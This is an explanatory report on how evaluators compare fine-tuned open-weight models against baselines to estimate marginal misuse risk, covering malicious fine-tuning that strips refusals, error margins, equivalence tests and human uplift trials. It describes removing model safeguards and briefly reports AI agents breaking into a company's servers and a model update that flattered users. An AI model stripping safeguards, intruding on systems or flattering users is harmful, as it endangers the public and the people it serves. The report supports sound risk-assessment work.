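# Choosing Comparison Baselines for Fine-Tuned Open-Weight Capability Results

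## What a baseline is and why open-weight assessments need one

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, anyone can download, run and modify. Before OpenAI published the weights of its language model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested the model on a set of long written questions about biological threats (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The version meant for release scored about 0% because it declined to answer. The team then trained it further until it stopped declining and had become better at biology, and its score rose above 20%, roughly what human experts scored.

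Whether a result is high depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI's tuned model beat the experts, but three open-weight models that other companies had already published did about as well, and OpenAI's closed model o3 did better. A reader who sees only the comparison with experts will think that OpenAI released something alarming, while a reader who sees only the comparison with the other open-weight models will think that little has changed.

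A baseline is the person, tool or model that an assessor compares a score against. A baseline that is an AI model is a comparison model.

### Where the score comes from

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and for some years they judged open-weight releases largely by how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that refusal rates describe only the released version, which an attacker has no reason to leave unchanged. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

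Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on narrower material. In malicious fine-tuning (MFT), assessors train the model as an attacker would, to stop refusing or to get better at harmful tasks, in order to estimate the worst case. Wallace and colleagues did both. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. A model trained or tuned not to refuse is called a helpful-only model. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from using a web browser. In cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused, the extra training changed the scores by less than the margin of error.

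Fine-tuning is one part of elicitation, which covers all the tuning, tools, prompts and repeated attempts an assessor uses to get a model's best performance. The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. Capture-the-flag challenges are security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional-level ones if it had 367 tries at each. A well-funded attacker working offline could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not. Matched elicitation means giving the comparison model the same tuning, tools and attempts as the tested model. The open-weight models compared with gpt-oss did not get matched elicitation, so their scores understate what a determined attacker could get from them.

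Many of the tests are proxy tests, which are harmless but measure a skill that a harmful task would also need. One that OpenAI used has the model find errors in ordinary laboratory protocols, a task on which an expert at the 80th percentile scores 54%. Proxy tests are safer to run than the harmful tasks themselves, and models seldom refuse them. A model that fails them probably lacks something an attacker would need, but a model that passes may still be unable to carry out a real operation.

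### Absolute risk, marginal risk and uplift

Suppose a hardware shop starts to sell a ladder long enough to reach upstairs windows. The town had 100 burglaries a year before the sale and has 103 a year afterwards. The absolute risk is 103 burglaries a year, the total once the ladder is on sale, whatever else is on sale. The marginal risk is 3 burglaries a year, the change the sale causes relative to a stated baseline, which here is the town without the ladder. Uplift is how much the ladder improves a particular person's ability. A burglar who could get into two houses in ten with his old tools and six with the ladder has an uplift of four houses in ten.

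These measures can easily differ. The uplift can be large but the marginal risk small if few burglars buy ladders and householders start to lock their upstairs windows. If the shop across the road had sold the same ladder for years, the town would already have had its 103 burglaries. The new shop's marginal risk would then be about zero, but the absolute risk would still be 103.

Safety engineers in older industries mostly work with absolute risk, meaning the severity of a harm together with its likelihood. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation rule that a failure which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Applying that rule doesn't require knowing how safe other aircraft are. AI developers seldom state such limits. They set thresholds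 on what a model can do and, increasingly, argue from marginal risk, which is measured against a baseline. According to the paper, developers use different baselines, which may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's.

A full estimate of marginal risk needs two estimates of risk, one without the models and one with them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first quantifies each step of a harmful scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. Wallace and colleagues used a much simpler approach that treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk. They list this as a limitation, since models with equal scores may differ in how easy they are to tune or run, or in how often they make things up.

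### The marginal-risk framework in six steps

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others build on, and open ones have widely available weights. The paper defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or pre-existing technologies such as web search. This definition allows either comparison, so the analyst has to choose the baseline.

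Their framework borrows from threat modelling in computer security, and they worked it through for, among other things, the automated search for software vulnerabilities:

1. Threat identification. The analyst names the misuse, the way in which someone would carry it out, and the people who might do so with the resources they have. A lone hacker and a state agency use different methods.
2. Existing risk, absent open models. Attackers had automated tools for finding vulnerabilities long before language models, some of them free.
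3. Existing defences, absent open models. Defenders run the same tools on their own software, layer their protections, and pay outsiders who report bugs.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. Against that background the analyst asks what open models add. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating vulnerability detection with open models. The comparison at this step need not be with the status quo. It can be with a hypothetical, such as releasing the same model only through a company's own interface, and the analyst then has to check how well that interface's safeguards work instead of assuming that they do.
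5. Ease of defending against new risks. Defences change in response to new threats, and defenders can use the models too, for instance to widen the coverage of their own testing tools.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The vulnerability analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence will not shift dramatically as models improve.

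"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" used a six-step framework to assess the marginal risk of open models. It found that the risk was low for vulnerability detection but considerable for sexually explicit images of real people made without consent. Open image models tuned to a particular person's likeness let non-experts do what had once taken skill with Photoshop, and these tuned models were already in circulation.

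The 2024 cybersecurity verdict is dated at the sixth step, and an analyst who goes through the steps today could not simply reuse it. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, in every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. That model is closed, but Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that open-weight models are only six to twelve months behind the frontier.

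Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They add that this does not make those studies wrong, only insufficient by themselves to show that open models increase the risk. To show what goes wrong without a stated baseline, they give the example of open language models that can produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, when the same information is on the public internet. Researchers can disagree about whether the same model is a threat because some focus on what it can produce and others on what is already available.

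The framework does not settle whether to release a model. It has no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of openness, and it covers only risks that someone has already thought of. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes one benefit of openness. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the company that runs the main site for sharing models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on advanced closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it.

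### Why a release that nobody can undo changes the question

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss, whose larger version was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month. A developer can ask hosting sites to stop distributing a file, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open release as one-directional, because a company can publish the weights of a closed model at any time but can never close an open one.

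Besides being unable to recall an open-weight model, the developer cannot watch how people use it or ban those who abuse it, and whoever runs the model can switch off any filter that came with it. These controls reduce the risk of a closed model, so its developer may reasonably offer quite a capable one. The risk of an open model depends almost entirely on what the model itself can do, including after an attacker fine-tunes it. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

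Wallace and colleagues also write that "the lack of meaningful post-release interventions" led them to give more weight than in OpenAI's previous releases to differential harm, the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies. They don't elaborate, but their reasoning seems to be that if a developer can do almost nothing after release, the decision that matters is whether to publish at all. That decision depends on what the weights would add to what is already available. Withholding them achieves little if attackers can already download something equally capable, but otherwise publishing permanently gives attackers something new. The developer therefore needs to know what is already available, which it can't learn from a fine-tuning study of its own model alone.

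The fact that no one can undo a release can also make a fixed ceiling look safer than a comparison. Each release joins the models with which a developer will compare the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope to let open-weight releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues accept part of this argument, and ask developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of small increases does not add up to a dangerous model.

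### Four candidate baselines

Assessments of open-weight models commonly use four baselines. Comparing a model with internet search tests whether it helps a person beyond what they could find with a browser. Comparing it with human experts tests whether it does the task as well as someone trained to do it. Comparing it with the best existing open-weight model tests whether the release gives attackers anything they cannot already download. Comparing it with closed frontier models, the most capable systems that companies keep on their own servers, tests whether the release would remove all control over an ability that has so far been available only under a company's supervision.

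A pre-AI baseline consists of the tools available before modern AI systems, usually approximated by internet search. A post-AI baseline includes everything available now, including the most capable models already released.

An assessor can use several baselines at once. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with experts, open-weight rivals and o3. When Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of its model Inkling in 2026, it mainly asked whether the release would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It ran its own fine-tuning study and concluded that this was unlikely. It also held that matching existing models was not enough to justify a release, since a model with no new dangerous abilities might still make existing ones meaningfully easier to use. It therefore separately assessed how accessible and customisable Inkling was and how it handled images and sound.

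## How a test score becomes a claim of marginal uplift

Fine-tuning a model and testing it gives an assessor a single score. Turning that score into a claim such as "this release adds little risk" takes five steps, and each rests on an assumption that may be false.

1. Score. The model answers a set of items and a grader marks them. The assessor assumes that the items measure the skill in question and that the elicitation brought out the model's best.
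2. Difference. The assessor subtracts the baseline's score, assuming that the gap comes from the model and not from better tools, more attempts or a kinder grader.
3. Uncertainty. A different set of equally good items would have produced a different gap. The assessor estimates how different, assuming that the items resemble a random sample of all the questions a tester might have written.
4. Real tasks. The assessor infers that whoever does better on the test would also do better at the work an attack requires.
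5. Harm. The assessor infers that better work leads to more damage. That depends on who would try, what they would otherwise have used, and how defenders respond.

Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, borrow four headings from social science for the ways a study can mislead. Construct validity concerns whether the measure captures the skill, internal validity whether the AI caused the difference, statistical conclusion validity whether chance could explain it, and external validity whether the result carries over to other people and settings. These correspond roughly to the steps from a test score to real tasks, but none of them covers harm.

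Calling a result "uplift" can obscure some of these steps. Uplift refers to what people can do, so a gap between two models' scores is at best indirect evidence of it. Kelly and colleagues found that leading organisations define the word in conflicting ways. The research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the word, but has applied it to changes in a model's performance between versions.

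### One score, six headlines

Every number in this example is invented. A developer fine-tunes its model, which then scores 60 on a 100-item test. The developer collects six other scores for comparison.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Gap in points | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using internet search | 25 | +35 | Model more than doubles the score of people searching online |
| Human experts | 54 | +6 | Model outperforms experts |
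| Best existing open-weight model, as released | 57 | +3 | Model edges ahead of open rivals |
| The same open-weight model after the same tuning | 62 | −2 | Release gives attackers nothing new |
| Closed model without refusals | 66 | −6 | Model trails the closed frontier |
| Closed model as deployed | 12 | +48 | Model scores five times as high as a leading chatbot |

The arithmetic behind all six comparisons is correct. The open-weight rival appears twice, and the gap is positive or negative depending on whether the rival got matched elicitation. The closed model also appears twice. Its score of 12 mostly measures how well its owner's safeguards work, and its score of 66 what it could do without them. The comparison with internet users is flawed because it sets a model working alone against people working with a browser. Nobody in the example has used the model, so we don't know how a person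 using it would score.

Subtracting one score from another makes sense only if both come from the same test. In *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that how closely the test conditions must match depends on the purpose. Evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders, according to the network. Prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, since a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. For a marginal-risk claim, a fair comparison therefore requires equal effort to get the best out of each model, which may mean using different prompts.

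### Points, ratios and the remaining gap

Some of the headlines use a difference in points and others a ratio. A developer can also report the share of the remaining gap, which is how much of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score the new model covers. With S for the tested model's score and B for the baseline's, both out of 100:

difference = S − B

ratio = S / B

share of remaining gap = (S − B) / (100 − B)

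The invented model scores 35 points higher than internet users, with a ratio of 2.4 and a share of 47%. It scores 3 points higher than the open-weight rival as released, with a ratio of 1.05 and a share of 7%.

The three measures can rank the same releases differently. Suppose one release raises the best available score on a test from 2 to 8 and another raises it from 84 to 92. The first has the larger ratio (4 against 1.1), but the second has the larger difference (8 points against 6) and closes half of the remaining gap to 100, while the first closes 6%. Ratios are especially unstable when the baseline is low. If the tested model scored 60 and the closed model's score fell from 12 to 1 because its owner tightened its refusals, the ratio would jump from 5 to 60 although the tested model had not changed. If the baseline model scores zero, as the released gpt-oss roughly did on the biological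 threat questions, the ratio is undefined.

The right measure depends on what the attacker needs. If each item stands for one independent attempt, the difference gives the number of extra successes per hundred attempts. If the attacker has to get through several stages in a row, ratios matter more, because they multiply from stage to stage. The share of the remaining gap closed is the most useful measure where failures have serious consequences, since going from 84 to 92 halves the number of failures. A developer that publishes both raw scores lets readers calculate any of these measures.

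None of the measures works at the ends of the scale. Two models that score 96 and 97 may differ greatly on harder problems, and the test cannot show it. The International Network calls such a test saturated and advises assessors of frontier models to watch for this. Scores can also tie at the bottom. Wallace and colleagues asked gpt-oss and o3 to carry out a cyber operation from start to finish in five simulated computer networks, and every model scored 0% unless it had hints. The tie is reassuring about absolute risk, since neither model could do the task without hints, but it shows very little about the marginal risk of one model over the other.

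### How large the margin of error is

On a test with pass-or-fail items, the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of the error due to chance alone, is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores as fractions, and n is the number of items each model answered. The formula assumes independent samples, as if each model had answered a different set of questions. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives these formulas for tests of language models and recommends reporting the standard error beside every score.

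The gap between the invented scores of 60 and 57 is 3 points, with a standard error of 7.0 and a margin of about 14 points either way. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a true deficit of 11 points to a true lead of 17. The other margins in the example run from 12 to 14 points, and only the gaps to internet users and to the closed model as deployed are larger than their margins. The claims "outperforms experts", "edges ahead", "nothing new" and "trails the closed frontier" all depend on differences that a new set of 100 items could easily reverse.

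Before running a test, an assessor can work out how many items it needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / d²

where d is the gap to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that a test of this size would detect a real gap of size d four times in five. For a gap of 3 points between scores of about 60 and 57, the formula gives about 4,200 items. Because d is squared, finding a gap half as large takes four times as many.

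Dangerous-capability tests are much smaller than that. For one of their biology tests, Wallace and colleagues asked PhD scientists to write laboratory procedures that were not available online, kept 52 of them, and compared models with experts on one question from each. A model that gets half of 52 questions right has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on its own score, before any comparison with a baseline.

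The simple formula can also understate the standard error. When several questions concern the same passage or procedure, a model that misunderstands it will tend to get them all wrong, so the test provides less information than the same number of independent questions would. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 result by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

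The "best existing open-weight model" used for comparison is usually whichever of several models scored highest, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck. That model's true ability is probably a little lower than its score, so the tested model's lead over it is probably a little larger than the difference in scores. Rankings are generally uncertain. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, re-analysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

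### What changes when both models answer the same items

The same questions tend to be hard for different models. If two models both fail the hardest thirty items, those items add nothing to the uncertainty about which model is better. A paired analysis uses this overlap by comparing the two models' scores item by item.

Suppose that in the invented example the tuned model and the open-weight rival both get 46 items right and both get 29 wrong. That leaves 25 items on which they disagree, with the tuned model right on 14 and the rival right on 11. The scores are still 60 and 57. The standard error now depends on how often the models disagree:

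SE = √( (q − D²)/n )

where q is the share of items on which they disagree (0.25) and D is the gap as a fraction (0.03). The margin falls from 14 points to about 10, and the number of items needed to detect a 3-point gap falls from about 4,200 to about 2,200. If the two models' successes had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 49 items and the margin would have been 14 points again.

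The saving depends on how alike the models are. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the paired variance is about p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score. For a score of 60%, that corresponds to disagreement on about 24% of items, close to the number in the example. Versions of one model are more alike. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared models with compressed copies of themselves and found that the typical pair disagreed on 12% of items.

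Asking each question several times also helps. Wang distinguishes two sources of noise, the choice of questions and the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Averaging over repeated answers removes most of the second. On a coding test with 164 questions, for a model that gets half of them right, Wang puts the smallest significant gap at 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. However, the average measures how often a model succeeds on a single try, and an attacker who can keep trying cares about the chance that at least one try works.

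The remaining uncertainty depends on what the assessor wants to know. In its *New Report*, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a test's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It notes that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. A risk assessor wants the second, because an attacker's questions won't be limited to those in the test.

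A paired comparison requires each model's result on each test item. A developer that copies a rival's total score from the rival's report has to use the wider, unpaired margin of error. Item-level results are scarce. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none came with item-level results for the tasks it relied on.

### Why a gap of a few points can matter

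Suppose an operation has five necessary steps and an attacker gets one try at each. If the chance of success at each step is 0.6, the chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. If it is 0.7, the overall chance is 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, so a ten-point improvement at each step more than doubles the number of attackers who succeed. If test scores carried over directly to steps, even the 3-point lead in the invented example, 0.60 against 0.57, would raise overall success from 6.0% to 7.8%, an increase of more than a quarter.

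The calculation is only as good as its assumptions:

- If the attacker can try each step three times, with independent chances, overall success goes from 72% to 87%. The difference is bigger than before, but the ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.2.
- If success at every step depends on the same underlying skill, so that a person who can do one can do them all, nothing compounds and overall success simply goes from 60% to 70%.
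- If the model does not help with one of the steps, such as delicate work by hand, and the attacker has a 5% chance there, overall success goes from 0.6% to 1.2%. It still nearly doubles, but only one more attacker in about 180 succeeds.

The direction is the same in every case, and a gap that looks trivial on a test can matter a good deal in a chain of tasks. Most of the tests that Wallace and colleagues used are proxies for steps they consider bottlenecks. A lead on such a test applies to a single stage, and how much it adds to the whole chain depends on the other stages.

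### "No significant difference" and the equivalence margin

A significance test checks whether chance alone could plausibly have produced the observed gap. If it could have, the researcher reports no significant difference, and many readers take this to mean that the two models perform about the same. They may, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. On 100 items, a model that was truly 8 points better than its rival would usually fail to show a significant lead, even in a paired analysis.

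The same difficulty arises in a laboratory trial with people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference in how many novices finished a sequence of laboratory tasks, with 5.2% finishing using language models and 6.6% using the internet alone. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with the models cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers calculated that, because so few novices finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

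Ordinary tests put the burden of proof on whoever claims a difference. This is appropriate when a drug company says its pill works. But the developer of an open-weight release would like to report no difference, and a small, noisy test makes that easier. A stricter threshold makes it easier still. Kelly and colleagues recommend a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new causal claims, which is a sensible guard against exaggerated benefits. An assessor who applied it to the comparison with existing open-weight models would need about 7,200 items, on independent samples, to have the same chance of detecting a 3-point lead as at 0.05.

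An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by requiring the assessor to state a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and then show that the true gap lies within it. The standard method is two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the new model is better by more than the margin and the other to rule out that it is worse by more than the margin. In practice, this means the entire 90% confidence interval for the gap has to fall within the margin. A marginal-risk claim needs only the first test, because a release that is much weaker than existing models does no harm on that account.

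In the paired version of the invented example, the upper limit for the lead is 3 + 1.645 × 5.0, or about 11 points. The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that its model is no more than 11 points better than the untuned rival. If it had promised to show that the lead was under 5 points, it would have failed. The number of items needed for such a claim, with 80% power and two models that are truly equal, is

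n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × q / m²

where m is the margin as a fraction. With q at 0.25 and a 5-point margin, that is about 620 items. If the new model is truly 3 points better, only 2 points separate it from the limit and the requirement rises to about 3,900. Singh uses the same formula to plan tests in both directions. Both one-sided tests then have to succeed, which brings the power down to about 60%, so his published item counts are somewhat low for that purpose.

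A defensible margin has to be based on something other than statistics, and the five-step calculation is one way to set it. Under a 5-point margin, an attacker's success rate could rise from 0.57 to 0.62 at each of five steps, which would increase the chance of overall success by half, from 6.0% to 9.2%. An assessor unwilling to accept an increase of more than a quarter would need a margin of about 2.6 points per step and about 2,300 items to test it.

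The choice of equivalence margin can decide the outcome. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) tested whether automatic measures of summary quality behave the same way in different languages. Under one margin, 56% of the comparisons came out as equivalent, and under another, 17%, and the researchers had no strong grounds for preferring either. Under a wide margin, even a detectable gap can pass as equivalent. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did measurably better in one language than in the other, by up to 4.8 points, but still passed because the margin was 10 points. If assessors choose the margin after seeing the results, they can nearly always find one that the results satisfy, so the margin means little unless they state it beforehand. Singh found that none of the 16 equivalence claims had stated a margin beforehand.

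Wallace and colleagues described their tuned model as "within noise" of three open-weight rivals on the biological threat questions and somewhat ahead on other biology tests, with a statistically significant lead on one. They concluded that gpt-oss posed a "minimal marginal risk" over existing open-weight models, but gave no figure for how large a lead would be more than minimal. They also warned that some of their intervals are several points wide, which makes it hard to conclude that two models are comparable. Their claim is therefore a judgement that the observed gaps looked small, and a reader with a stricter threshold could disagree.

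### From the test to real tasks, and from tasks to harm

Adding test items makes the estimate of the gap more precise, but it does not make the test more like an attack. Fine-tuning adds another difficulty, because the assessor may train the model on material that resembles the test. Its score can then rise more than its practical skill, making its lead over an untuned comparison model look larger than it is. To guard against this, Wallace and colleagues did not report the tuned model's scores on the easier security puzzles, which they had used for training, and they blocked websites that contained solutions to the rest.

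Scores can also mislead because a test doesn't measure how well a person can use the model. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial came from families that do very well on biology benchmarks, yet novices who used them finished no more often than those who didn't. One explanation the researchers offer is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. This problem may affect some models more than others, so a model's rank on a test may not match its rank in usefulness to novices.

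The last step is to infer harm from task scores. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a method for deciding whether to replace an existing process with an AI system, and it recommends reporting marginal risk separately for each baseline. Marginal risk is a difference between risks, but a capability test produces scores, so *MARIA* assumes that "higher capability, if left uncontrolled, also implies higher potential for harm". Open-weight models fit the "uncontrolled" condition better than most systems do, since their developer can't control them after release. But the assumption gives only the direction of the change in risk, and the size of the change depends on how people behave.

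To extend the invented example, suppose that 50 people a year attempt a five-step attack with the best existing open-weight model as released, and that 6.0% of them succeed, or 3.0 a year. If all of them switch to the new model, 3.9 succeed. If only ten switch, 3.2 succeed. If they would have tuned the old model anyway, 9.2% would already succeed, and the new release would add nothing. Suppose instead that all 50 switch and that the new model is also easier to run, so ten more people attempt the attack. The total rises to 4.7 successes a year, and almost half of the increase comes from the ten newcomers, whose number the test does not measure.

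## Internet search and tools without AI as the baseline

A score from a fine-tuning study does not account for the person who would use the model or the internet access that person already has. Researchers can account for both in an uplift trial, where some people get a model and others use only the internet.

### How an uplift trial works

The researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about and set everyone the same task. They assign each person at random to one of two groups. The control group may search the internet, and the treatment group may search the internet and also use a model. Since chance alone decides who gets the model, the groups should be alike on average in knowledge, patience and everything else that affects the result. A difference too large to be luck then comes from the model. With P for the share of a group that succeeds,

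uplift = P(internet and model) − P(internet alone)

When graders mark on a scale, the researchers subtract average marks instead.

The result holds for one AI system, one outcome, one kind of person and one kind of control group. Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to name all four instead of using the label "human uplift study", which leaves them out.

Most fine-tuning studies, including the one by Wallace and colleagues, test the model alone. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) favors testing people with the model because a person can tailor prompts, correct the model's mistakes and follow up, and so get better information than a fixed list of questions would produce. People using a model can also do worse than the model alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found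 that novices using models scored 25% on a molecular biology test on which models working alone scored 49%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices using models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. An assessor therefore can't estimate uplift by applying a standard adjustment to a model's own score.

Trials with people are expensive and risky. OpenAI limited its sample partly because more people learn about biological threats each time a trial is repeated. A trial of a maliciously fine-tuned model would also require giving dozens of volunteers access to that model.

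For a long time, researchers seldom made this comparison. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven analyses of misuse. Four of them, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological threats, contained no evidence of marginal risk, meaning that they did not show what open models added to what people could already do.

### The 2024 trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, describes an exercise in which teams of three played hostile groups in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet plus one of two language models from summer 2023. Every team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan. Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. The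 researchers combined the two scores as the square root of their product, so a plan with 9 for one and 1 for the other got 3, rather than the 5 that a simple average would give.

Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a model, and they concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models could help with. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because the trial compared only four teams with eight, leaving aside three extra teams added to study the effect of experience. With so few teams, a model would have to raise scores by nearly twice the typical spread between teams for a comparison of team averages to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Mouton and colleagues say that differences in the teams' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to a model.

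OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams and had more participants. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. Each person completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Experts marked the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41.

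None of these gains was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. If OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, it would have needed no correction and that gain would have been significant. The correction guards against false alarms, but OpenAI wanted the trial to serve as a tripwire, and it acknowledges that missing a danger may then be much worse than raising a false alarm. The results are fairly described as mild but inconclusive uplift rather than no uplift.

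The gap between biologists and students is harder to interpret because the two groups used different models. The biologists used a helpful-only version of GPT-4, while the students used the ordinary version and spent a good deal of time trying to get around its refusals. The biologists may have gained more because they knew more, or because their model answered more. Some of the gain in completeness scores may also reflect how much people wrote, since language models write long answers and people who search the web don't always write down every detail they find.

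### Two trials in 2026 with opposite results

Hong and colleagues went beyond written plans and had 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, work alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks were pipetting accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Nobody gave the participants protocols or told them which materials to use. The treatment group had the leading closed models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests switched off.

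Only 4 people with models (5.2%) and 5 without (6.6%) finished the core sequence, so the other results are more informative. In cell culture, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference, although dropping people after random assignment makes it less certain that the groups are comparable. The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models than of the control group got that far.

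Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the internet-only rate, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned test. Still, it is better evidence than the headline figure, and it suggests a modest benefit.

Zhang and colleagues published their trial in the same month. Their 57 participants worked at computers on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices' accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models, roughly 3.4 times as high. The paper reported that novices with models were about four times as accurate, but its figure of 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, is a ratio of odds (successes per failure). On a test of practical virology knowledge,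 novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts using the internet scored 22%.

Ten people without a science background took the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without models, so the sample for those tests was smaller than the number of answers suggests. Forty-seven people who could program did the computational tasks, usually one each.

The trials differ mainly in what participants had to do, and an attacker needs both kinds of skill. Both trials included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In the computer trial, novices could often submit what the model wrote, and 81% of those with models reported getting direct answers to key questions. In the laboratory trial, novices had to carry out the advice by hand, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

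### Trials before release, and the missing open-weight trial

Developers also run trials on their own models before release. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They point out that such studies usually test one model at a time, whereas an attacker can combine several, and that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants.

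*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a much larger trial. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people without specialist expertise, checked the backgrounds of the 2,000 or more who registered, and ended up with 527 usable red teams (people who play the attacker). They compared a pre-release frontier model against internet access, using three groups that they tried to balance for earlier experience with language models. If the teams were spread evenly, each group had about 44 in each of the four CBRN fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). That would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 25% to 53%, but not a rise from 25% to 35%.

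No published trial from 2026 seems to have given its treatment group a model identified as open-weight, or one that assessors had maliciously fine-tuned. The closest precedent is the 2024 trial in which OpenAI's biologists used a GPT-4 that did not refuse.

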